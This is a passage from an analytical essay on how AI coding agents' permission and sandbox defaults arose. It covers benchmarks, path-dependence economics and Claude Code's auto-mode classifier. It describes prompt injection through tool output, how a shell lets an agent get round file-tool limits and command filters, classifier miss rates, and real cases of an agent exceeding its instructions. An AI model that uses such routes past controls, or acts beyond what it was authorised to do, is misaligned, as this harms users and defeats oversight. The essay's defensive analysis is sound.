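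None of this shows that a company removed an approval step to raise its score, and the timing counts against a strong version of the theory. LangChain had tool-using agents without approval steps in 2022, before these benchmarks existed. By 2025, benchmark scores had become a standard selling point, yet several leading products asked for approval, even though an ordinary pass rate gives no credit for doing so. Terminal-Bench's developers needed an agent of their own because of these prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* classifies Claude Code's default mode as asking by default. LangChain has moved in the same direction. Its *Approval modes* describes a coding agent that by default asks before it edits files, runs shell commands or makes web requests.

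Benchmarks have not always favoured letting the model choose every step. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, compares published scores for GPT-4o on SWE-bench tasks. The scores range from 23.2% in SWE-agent, which lets the model choose each step, to 38.8% in Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of locating the fault, writing a repair and checking it. Loops began to score higher as models became better at choosing their own steps.

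Some benchmarks do score security. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat system, a bank and a travel agency. It has 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill from an invoice, and a set of attacker goals, such as sending money to a different account. The attacker's instructions appear in the text that the agent's tools return. Combining the tasks and goals gives 629 security tests.

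AgentDojo reports three numbers: how often the agent completes its task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Ordinary code determines each result by checking the final state of the simulation, such as whether money was transferred. An agent that refuses to do anything never lets the attacker succeed, but it scores zero on the first two measures. Researchers can therefore see how much a protection reduces task completion, and many use AgentDojo to compare safer agent designs. A filter or a different loop can improve an agent's scores, but a permission prompt can't, because AgentDojo runs without a user to answer it.

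*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) covers harm without an attacker by testing whether coding agents go beyond what the user authorised on harmless tasks. It uses 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four products. Its designers found that they could not simply state the permitted scope in the request, because the agent would then only have to match its actions to the text, whereas real users leave much of the scope unstated. They describe it as the first benchmark dedicated to this behaviour on such tasks. It appeared several years after developers began ranking agents by pass rate.

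Benchmarks therefore probably had a modest effect on products, giving companies a reason to make the unattended mode work well but no comparable reason to improve the permission prompt or the sandbox.

### Training inside a harness

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices in successful attempts. For a coding agent, this amounts to running a benchmark and then adjusting the model. The same software can be used for benchmarking and training. Terminal-Bench's developers hoped from the start to train agents in their harness. Terminus-2 can record the token data and probabilities that reinforcement learning needs, and mini-SWE-agent's developers recommend their harness for training too.

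Human approval is even less practical in model training than in a benchmark. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, trained a model to imitate 576 successful runs, which they considered a small set. Those runs contained 36,259 model turns, and a person taking ten seconds to approve each one would have needed about 100 hours.

A model trained only in unattended loops has never had a person refuse an action and has gained nothing by asking first. The reply format can also leave little room for a question. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the parts of a reply in the Terminus 2 format as an analysis, a plan, commands and a marker for whether the task is complete. Such training plausibly makes models less likely to consult a user, but these studies measured task success and not this effect.

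Laboratories disclose little about their own training harnesses. OpenAI's *Local shell* describes a tool for running commands that works with only one model, codex-mini-latest, and names Codex CLI as the reference implementation. The restriction suggests that OpenAI fitted the model to the harness. Chase said in an interview with Sequoia Capital that Anthropic fine-tunes its models on certain file-editing tools, while OpenAI trains heavily on Bash. He also said that harnesses at the top of the leaderboards do well partly because their developers know which tools each model was trained on. Chase builds harnesses for other companies' models, so this is an informed outsider's account.

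Open models provide firmer evidence, because researchers can compare a model before and after training. Thangarajah and colleagues point out that the main public collections of runs used to train coding agents all come from OpenHands. They tested both the original models and versions trained on such runs in four harnesses. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved.

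| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, original | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, original | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, trained from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model scores 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the gap to training in one harness, because the original models' scores vary less between harnesses, but their figures support a weaker claim. Qwen3-32B, without the extra training, also drops in mini-SWE-agent, from 29% to 8%, a larger proportional loss than the Nebius model's. The trained model beats its original in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode, where the software could not read the format of the model's tool calls and most runs contained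 no usable action.

Training in OpenHands mostly transferred to other harnesses, but unevenly. The Nebius model gained 24.5 points in its training harness and only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a similar result from Polar, a system for training agents, in which the same model gained between 0.6 and 22.6 points depending on the harness.

### Whether a different harness lowers performance

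The choice of harness now seems to have little effect on the strongest models' pass rates. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 on their 45 hardest tasks. It solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. With the earlier Claude Opus 5, removing either the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Code changed the result by at most one task. If Anthropic's training had tied these models closely to particular tools, they should have solved fewer tasks after those changes.

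*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three large open models on 642 tasks. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

The choice of harness still makes a large difference for some combinations of model and task. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, probably in part because it did not ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) automatically built a harness for each of several models and tested the harnesses on security tasks. The harness built for one model lowered another model's success rate by 12.2 points. A harness built for a different model raised Gemma-4-31B's score by 24.5 points, while the one built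 for Gemma-4-31B raised it by 32.2.

Developers who test a safer harness only with existing models may therefore underrate it, because the scores reflect the models' unfamiliarity with the harness as well as the quality of its design. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) demonstrates this on small web tasks with an ordinary interface change that let the model send several clicks at once. The existing model scored lower with the new interface, even though that interface allowed slightly better results in principle. After further training in the new interface, the model did better than a model that had continued training in the old one.

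The same could happen with a harness that isolates untrusted text or refuses some commands. A company that trains its own models can remove the disadvantage by training in the new harness, but a developer who rents a closed model usually can't. Broader training might help everyone. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training across many harnesses improved skills such as recovering from errors and handling unfamiliar interfaces. But variety alone may not be enough. One model that Thangarajah and colleagues tested had trained on runs in several formats, yet it solved about half the tasks in both OpenHands and Claude Code but only 26% in OpenCode and 16% in mini-SWE-agent.

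## How an early choice becomes hard to reverse

A developer who tries a safer harness with a model trained on a different one may see a lower score and go back to the old harness. The old harness has the advantage partly because other people adopted it first. Economists have studied this pattern since the 1980s. They call it path dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. Path dependence can end in lock-in, where each user would lose more than they gain by leaving an established choice, even if a better one exists. Economists disagree about how often lock-in keeps a real mistake in place.

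### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes a market in which two technologies compete for adopters and each improves as more people adopt it. Economists call this property increasing returns. A programming library has this property if, for example, its users report faults, write tutorials and connect it to other products.

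Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Each takes whichever technology offers more at that moment and keeps it for good. Half are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who prefer B. Each gains a fixed amount plus a return for every earlier adopter:

| Adopter | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

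Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B, and r and s are the returns per earlier adopter.

Suppose R-types value A at 10 and B at 8, S-types value them the other way round, and each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.1 to its value. If an R-type arrives first, they choose A, and an S-type who comes next chooses B. But if A has 30 adopters and B has 5, an S-type gets 8 + 3 = 11 from A and only 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 from B, so they choose A despite preferring B.

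Each type's choice depends only on A's lead, d = n_A − n_B. An S-type chooses A when 8 + 0.1n_A is greater than 10 + 0.1n_B, which happens when d is more than 20. R-types likewise choose B when B leads by more than 20. Once either technology has such a lead, every later adopter chooses it and its lead keeps growing.

Until then, the lead rises by one whenever an R-type arrives and falls by one whenever an S-type arrives, each with a probability of one half. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, treats this as a random walk with two absorbing barriers. It is the same problem as that of a gambler who bets on coin tosses until he either reaches a target or goes broke. If adopters who are exactly indifferent follow their natural preference, the barriers are at +21 and −21. The chance that A wins from a lead of x is the average of its chances one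 step up and one step down, so it rises in a straight line between the barriers:

p(x) = (x + 21) / 42

| A's lead | Chance that A locks in | Average number of further adopters before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 26% | 341 |
| 0 | 50% | 441 |
| 5 | 62% | 416 |
| 10 | 74% | 341 |
| 15 | 86% | 216 |
| 20 | 98% | 41 |

After 100 adopters, one side can easily lead by 10 through luck alone, just as 100 coin tosses can easily give 55 heads. But that lead raises the side's odds of winning from even to almost three to one.

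Everyone in the model chooses carefully and rationally, knowing what both technologies currently offer. The outcome is unpredictable because an observer doesn't know the order in which adopters arrive, which is what Arthur means by "small events". *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the article, compares this case with two others. If adoption doesn't change a technology's value, R-types always choose A, S-types always choose B, and each technology gets about half the market. If adoption lowers a technology's value, for instance by making a scarce input more expensive, adopters turn to whichever technology is behind, and the market again splits evenly. Small events average out in both of these cases and decide the outcome only if returns increase with adoption.

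If 1,000 people have chosen A and nobody has chosen B, A is worth 108 to the next S-type and 110 to the next R-type. B's fixed value to an S-type is 10, so it must improve by more than 98 to attract the next one, and by more than 102 to attract an R-type. An improvement of 98.5 would give B only a 14% chance of taking over the market, because a few R-types arriving early would choose A and raise its value to S-types above B's again. Arthur therefore concluded that after lock-in, small subsidies for the losing technology achieve nothing, while a large enough one drives out the winner.

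These figures assume that the returns to adoption keep rising. Arthur noted that if they level off, the two technologies can share the market. Returns plausibly level off for agent frameworks, since the ten-thousandth user of a library probably adds less value than the hundredth, and several frameworks do coexist. The model is therefore a better guide to features that nearly all frameworks share, such as the single growing context, than to competition between frameworks.

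### A security benefit that adopters do not perceive

The model can also represent security. Suppose B spares each adopter future losses worth 5, but adopters do not see this benefit when they choose. B is then actually worth 13 to the first R-type and 15 to the first S-type, so it is the better choice for everybody from the start. But adopters still compare 10 with 8, so the barriers stay at +21 and −21. A still wins half the time, and would do so even if the unseen benefit were worth 50.

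If adopters perceived the full benefit, even R-types would choose B from the start, so no one would adopt A. If they perceived only a fifth of it, a visible benefit of 1, the barriers would move to +31 and −11, and A's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 26%.

Timing matters as much as visibility, because the same discovery can reverse a small lead but not a large one. If a public attack reveals the whole benefit of 5 when A leads by 25, every new adopter chooses B and the lead disappears. If the attack happens when A leads by 75, even S-types get more from A (8 + 7.5 = 15.5, against 15 from B, counting only A's lead in adopters), so new adopters keep choosing A.

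Real adopters of agent software have some awareness of security, and some companies employ people to assess it, so the zero in this example is a limiting case. It does fit a developer who tries out a framework for an afternoon and encounters no attacker.

### QWERTY and its critics

The best-known historical example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the QWERTY layout became the standard through partly accidental events. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his early machine because neighbouring typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, jammed when struck in quick succession. Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873 and completed the layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 of these machines, and rivals were appearing that did not mechanically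 need the QWERTY order. Some used an "Ideal" keyboard, which put ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words in one row.

David thinks touch typing tipped the balance. It arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard from the beginning. He identifies three conditions that then produced lock-in:

- Technical interrelatedness: a typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its keyboard.
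- Economies of scale: each additional QWERTY typist or machine made the whole system cheaper to use, and so attracted more.
- Quasi-irreversibility: a typist could not easily unlearn a layout, while a manufacturer could change one cheaply.

The manufacturers therefore adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option, although these machines had no mechanical need for it. David concluded that competition had led to "standardization on the wrong system". As evidence, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to these experiments, the faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

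Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) attacked that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys*. According to their popular summary, Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), the Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words per minute. A comparison group of 18 had further training on QWERTY and improved by only 28%. But the Navy's report compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak group, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start alone removed almost half of the QWERTY group's measured gain. They also cite a later researcher, Earle Strong, who reported that Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, had conducted the experiment himself.

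Strong ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who received extra QWERTY training. Strong advised against switching. His groups were small, and because all the typists already knew QWERTY, the test didn't address whether beginners should learn Dvorak. Still, his test is better evidence than the Navy study, and it undermines the claim that employers were ignoring an enormous profit.

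Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the claim that QWERTY faced little competition. Newspapers reported many typing contests in 1888 and 1889, and users of the rival Caligraph won some and claimed speed records. Computers later made retraining almost the only expense of changing layouts, and few people switched, but David had blamed the lock-in on the expense of retraining.

### Three degrees of path dependence

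The critics' more lasting contribution is a classification in Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, which separates three claims that people often treat as one.

| Degree | What happened | Was it an error? |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice persists, and it is as good as any other | No |
| Second | An early choice proves inferior, but nobody could have known this at the time | Regrettable, but not an avoidable error |
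| Third | An early choice is inferior, and people knew, or know now, of a feasible way to do better | Yes, and a remediable one |

A country that drives on the left because of some forgotten custom is a first-degree case, and a factory built around a fuel that unexpectedly becomes scarce is a second-degree case. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that both are common but think third-degree cases are rare, because somebody must know of the better option and yet fail to profit from promoting it. In Arthur's model, nobody can profit from promoting the better technology, because adopters look only at present payoffs and nobody owns either technology. In practice, an owner of B could sell it below cost to the first adopters and recover the money from later ones.

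They cite video recorders as an example of an early lead that did not last. Sony had sold its Betamax recorder for two years, and almost monopolised the American market, when RCA introduced machines using the rival VHS format in 1977. VHS could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax, and within months it was outselling Betamax. Buyers could see the advantage at once, as with the visible benefit in the model, and Sony's lead was still small compared with the market to come.

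Liebowitz and Margolis's argument applies less well to security. A company can advertise a four-hour tape, but customers can't easily check a promise of fewer break-ins. Liebowitz and Margolis also see patents and similar rights as a way to reward whoever promotes the superior technology. Nobody owned the basic agent loop, which came from a published paper and could be freely copied, so nobody stood to collect the profits from a better one. A company can still promote a safer product, but it needs customers who value the difference.

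David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that his critics had mistaken the QWERTY example for the theory of path dependence. An outcome can depend on history without being inefficient, so the quality of the keyboard does not decide whether path dependence exists. He also disagreed with his critics about the burden of proof, which he placed on those who believe the market picked the best option. Standard economic theory gives no reason to presume that it did when each person's choice affects the value of everyone else's. He called it circular to argue that a costly mistake cannot exist because somebody would already have made money by correcting it.

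David's most useful point for software is that patching a flawed system can end up costing more than a better system would have cost at the beginning. People who inherit the system usually patch it because, at each step, that is cheaper than starting again. His example was the millennium bug, the failure of old programs to handle dates after 1999, which he expected to cost the world about $300 billion. An analyst who looks only at the patched system and treats past spending as unavoidable will miss most of the cost of the original choice.

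David declined to defend the Navy figures in detail, and the dispute was still going when the economist Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, called his latest answer to the critics "surprisingly weak and tentative". The critics have the better case on the keyboard itself. QWERTY shows that a choice can outlive its original purpose, but it is a poor example of an expensive mistake. However, the critics' evidence about typing speeds does not count against Arthur's mechanism, and their own classification allows for third-degree errors wherever buyers cannot see what they are losing.

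Whether an agent default is a second-degree or third-degree case depends on what was known when developers chose it. Copying the ReAct loop in October 2022, before researchers had described indirect prompt injection, was at worst a second-degree case, but copying it today could be a third-degree one.

### Installed base and switching costs

In Arthur's model nobody switches, so lock-in affects only newcomers. Real technologies also have an installed base, the systems and users already committed to them. Langlois and Savage, in *Standards, Modularity, and Innovation*, credit the influential models of this problem to the economists Katz and Shapiro (1985) and Farrell and Saloner (1985).

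Katz and Shapiro studied network effects, in which a product's value to each user depends on how many others use it. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is worth more to a railway if more connecting lines use it. Buyers in a market with network effects have to guess which network will be large, so a technology can win because people expected it to.

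Farrell and Saloner studied when a group of users will move together to a better standard. If all of them know that the others want to move, they do. If they are unsure, they may all stay with the old standard, each waiting for someone else to switch first. The first user to switch is also at a disadvantage until others follow, having left a large network for one with no other users.

The earlier numbers can illustrate this if everyone's payoff now also rises with the current number of users. Suppose 1,000 people use A, and all of them know that B carries the extra security benefit of 5. An R-type gets 110 from A. If everybody moved to B, an R-type would get 8 + 5 + 100 = 113, and an S-type would go from 108 to 115. But an R-type who moved alone would get about 13.

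Whether all users should move to B depends on the cost of switching. If switching costs each person 1, everyone gains from moving together. If it costs 10, everyone loses, so they should stay with A even though B is better. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, an online reading guide, calls the first case an inefficient equilibrium because no user gains by leaving alone, but all would gain by leaving together. This case is a third-degree error only if there is an affordable way to get everyone to move.

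*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to the shared systems through which agents will interact with each other and with outside services. It warns that insecure infrastructure could be hard to replace once it is widespread, because anyone who leaves a common protocol loses traffic, and a new one brings benefits only after enough others have switched.

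One precedent is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the internet's networks use to announce which destinations they can reach. BGP has no built-in way to verify these announcements. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube inside the country but accidentally announced its false route to the rest of the world, taking YouTube offline globally. A verifiable version of the protocol exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it, even after this outage.

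Chan and colleagues also point out that some tools are useful without wide adoption. A communication protocol is useless unless the other party uses it too, but tools for supervising an agent or undoing its actions help the first person who installs them. The same distinction applies to the six choices in an agent loop. A developer can put an agent in a sandbox without asking anyone else and without losing any network benefits. Changing how agents connect to outside tools is harder, because a standard such as MCP is valuable because many tools already support it. Keeping untrusted text out of the main context falls between the two, since one developer can do it alone but may lose the benefit of models, examples and add-ons made for the usual loop.

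### Who pays for an insecure choice

Switching costs might keep users on an insecure system they would like to leave. The people who could secure it often have little wish to change it. Anderson and Moore argued in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that systems are especially likely to fail when the people who guard them do not suffer the consequences.

Fraud at cash machines is one example. The United States and Britain used much the same technology but had different rules about who paid for a disputed withdrawal. In the United States, the bank had to refund the customer unless it could show that the customer was wrong. In Britain, the customer generally had to prove that the bank had made a mistake. British banks therefore had less reason to take complaints seriously, and they grew careless and suffered a wave of fraud.

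If an agent leaks confidential emails, the leak harms the user and the senders, not the developer who gave the agent such wide access. The developer may lose some reputation, but the senders never chose the software and can't switch to a competing product.

Anderson and Moore add that competition for an early lead makes this worse. The maker of a new platform has to attract other companies to build products for it, and security requirements make their work harder, so it is rational to neglect security while the market is open and add it after winning. Protection is therefore weakest in the period when, in Arthur's model, small differences decide the outcome. By the time the winner can improve security without risking its lead, thousands of products may rely on the permissive design.

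Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that the market may supply less user supervision of agents than society needs. Companies have good reasons to offer supervision tools, since supervision makes agents more usable. But a company that earns money when agents buy things or view advertisements might hesitate to let users restrict those activities.

### Why individuals keep a default

People also leave settings alone when changing them would take only a minute and wouldn't depend on anyone else. Psychologists and economists who study defaults usually give three reasons. Changing a setting takes effort, including working out what to change it to. People may read a default as a recommendation from someone who knows better. And many never notice that they have a choice.

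*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson, 2019), a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, found that making an option the default raised the rate at which people ended up with it by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Roughly speaking, if half of people choose an option when it is not the default, about three-quarters end up with it when it is.

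Results varied widely around the average. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults worked better for consumer decisions than for environmental ones. They also worked better when people took them as advice or as the existing state of affairs, which supports the second of the three reasons.

Such results may apply less to software developers, who can read the documentation and for whom setting up a library is part of the job. But an agent framework has dozens of settings, and a newcomer has good reason to assume that its makers chose them sensibly. If so, a permissive default removes a protection and also leads the newcomer to think it was unnecessary.

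The effect is probably weaker for restrictive defaults, because they get in the way, as LangChain's opt-in flag did for Langflow's developers. A missing sandbox never stops anyone's work that way, so permissive settings survive inattention much more reliably than protective ones. A vendor who makes a product secure by default still has to make it usable with the protections on.

### Four tests for an established default

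An insecure default may last for years because it is locked in, because it is the best available choice, or because people have not got round to changing it. Four tests help to tell these explanations apart, for agents and for older cases such as telnet.

1. Did a real alternative exist early? David requires at least two feasible paths, each stable enough that people who took one would not soon have drifted back to the other. For an agent default, this means a design that developers could have built with the models of the time and that would have done useful work. A proposal that nobody could yet make work does not count.

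2. Did accident or convenience decide? By "historical accident" David does not mean that a choice was random or foolish. He means that people made it for reasons unrelated to the consequences that matter now. Sholes moved his keys to stop jams and was not thinking about touch typists. A developer who gives an agent full access because it makes a demonstration easier has a perfectly good reason, but it has nothing to do with attackers. If the developer considered the attackers and accepted the risk, the choice fails this test.

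3. Do returns increase with adoption? There should be an identifiable way in which each new user makes the choice more valuable to the next, such as compatible tools, trained models or shared skills. If there is none, the default may persist through inattention alone, and a vendor can change it with a software update.

4. Is the established choice worse once switching costs are counted? The comparison has to include retraining, rewriting and lost compatibility on one side. On the other it has to include the continuing cost of patches, as David argues, and the losses of people who never chose the system, as Anderson and Moore's argument implies. The answer can differ between old and new systems. A company with a thousand working agents may be right to keep a design that a company building its first agent should avoid.

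## Permission and sandbox defaults in agents people use now

A vendor can ship an update that changes when an agent asks for approval, since one user's setting doesn't depend on anyone else's. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Code, which used to ask its user before it edited a file or ran a command. By November, it normally sent risky actions to a second model for review instead. Other companies made different choices, so what an agent may do by default depends heavily on which one a person installs.

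### Defaults across products

The widest comparison is *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, in which Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 production systems as of April 2026. They worked from public documentation, company blogs and incident reports. Sixteen systems let users limit which files, tools or networks the agent reaches, 15 can ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 accept rules written in advance. None lets users label data sources as trusted or untrusted, although eight academic papers propose this.

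These counts show which features exist, but a feature may be off until someone finds it and turns it on. Wang, Li and Tian use four classes to describe what a system does before anyone configures it.

| Default | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The agent may do anything until the user restricts it | Aider, which has no sandbox |
| Partial | Common actions go ahead and riskier ones need approval | Claude Code (in April 2026), Cursor |
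| Closed | The agent stays within tight limits until the user widens them | Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI |
| Tiered | Different layers of the system have different defaults | OpenClaw, Amazon Bedrock |

The classes are imprecise. Wang, Li and Tian also list Cursor's Auto-Run and Copilot CLI's "YOLO" mode as open, but users have to turn those modes on. They define a closed default as one that denies all actions, yet Codex can edit files in the user's project from the start.

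*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents in more detail. The two middle columns below describe the agents' built-in tools for reading and editing files.

| Product | Files in the project | Files elsewhere | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (before auto mode) | Asks before writing | Asks | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write | On, with fallback |
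| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses | Optional |

"Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the product offers to rerun it outside. The last column matters most, because an agent with a shell can get around the limits on its file tools. If Gemini CLI's file tool can't open a file outside the project, the agent can try to print it with `cat`. Most of these products filter commands by their text, but there are too many ways to write the same operation. Someone who blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting a file, also has to think of `unlink`, `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove`. A sandbox limits what a command can do however the agent writes it, but only two of the six products turn one on by default.

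Codex comes closest to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. According to OpenAI, it starts with network access off and an operating-system sandbox that typically confines it to the current project. A user has to change both the sandbox mode and the approval policy to remove all limits. OpenAI's own configuration, described in *Running Codex safely*, does not let staff turn the sandbox off.

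Accounts differ on the defaults in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people host themselves and connect to their messaging apps. Wang, Li and Tian write that by default it denies tools at the agent level and allows them inside a sandbox. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, report that by default it ran whatever tool calls the model chose, with no second check, and that users had to set up the sandbox and approval lists themselves. They tested version 2026.3.12, so their account is better evidence for that version. Wang, Li and Tian relied on documentation and gave no version number. The two accounts may also describe the same program, one with its sandbox on and the other with it off.

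*AgentWorm* surveys OpenClaw configurations that people had made public. None had the controls enabled that would have stopped the paper's self-copying attack, although OpenClaw's sandbox stopped it completely in tests. People who publish their configurations may differ from those who don't, and a configuration file doesn't show whether its owner runs the whole program on a separate machine. Even so, the result fits research on defaults showing that most people leave optional settings alone.

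### How Claude Code stopped asking

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file edit and shell command. Anthropic called this default "purposefully conservative" in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which announced a replacement. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts proposed actions into safe and unsafe) decides in place of the user.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
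| 24 March | Auto mode appears as a research preview on the Team plan |
| 10 July | It becomes available to all users |
| 14 August | New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
| Between September and November | Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan start in auto mode |

Anthropic's *Permission modes* identifies the last step only by version number, 2.1.283, which places it between 2 September and 12 November. Version 2.1.258 was current on 2 September, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (2026). The product had reached version 2.1.322 by 12 November, when Soldani (2026) checked his *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against it.

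Anthropic also tightened some defaults in this period. Some scripted runs of Claude Code with nobody present used to start in auto mode. From version 2.1.302, they start in manual mode unless the script chooses another mode. In these manual-mode runs, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or program supplied by the developer grants it.

Anthropic made the change because of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026, when the company published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the figure was 97%.

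Most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledged, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. According to the August article, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks, so they were willing to refuse when they had something worth reading. The article also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all permission prompts. Asking by default gave no protection in those sessions, because the user had already switched it off.

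Independent research also suggests that people approve actions they shouldn't. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115 more about how they make such decisions, Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

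Anthropic could also reduce prompts by having the harness automatically approve commands that stay inside a sandbox. The company reported that this cut prompts by 84%, a figure that Wang, Li and Tian cite. But it considered sandboxes high-maintenance, because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Anthropic left the sandbox optional and made the classifier the default.

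OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex but kept the sandbox in place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". When Codex asks to cross the sandbox boundary, a second agent can answer in place of the user. Turning the feature on does not give Codex network access or make more folders writable. If the reviewer wrongly approves one request, the sandbox still applies to everything else.

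### What the classifier sees

Auto mode lets most file reads and most edits inside the project go ahead without review. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools generally go to the classifier. In the original design, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons at more length before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

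The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the text that tools return. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send a password file to some address, and the agent tries to do it. The page's text cannot influence the classifier, because the classifier never receives it. The attempt to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned is enough for the classifier to block the action. A separate check scans tool output for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

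Anthropic published a threat model with this design. It lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

- it goes further than the user wanted in trying to help
- it makes an honest mistake about what an action will affect
- it follows a prompt injection
- it pursues a goal of its own

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for excessive helpfulness and honest mistakes, because it had examples of both from internal testing of its models. This is much closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder asked of designers than anything in LangChain's early history. Anthropic changed the default for convenience, but it considered attackers when choosing what would replace the permission prompts, and it published the remaining errors.

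### How often automatic approval fails

The classifier is estimated to let through about 6% to 54% of dangerous or unauthorised actions, depending on the test. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest estimate.

| What Claude Code's classifier had to catch | Cases | Missed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
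| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic |
| Real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 52 | 17% | Anthropic |
| Out-of-scope actions after ambiguous requests | 24 | 54% | Yang, Zhou and colleagues |

The 17% figure comes from actions that Claude attempted while working for Anthropic employees. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

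Anthropic compared the classifier with people in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the experiment measured. In each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused about 5% of the time.

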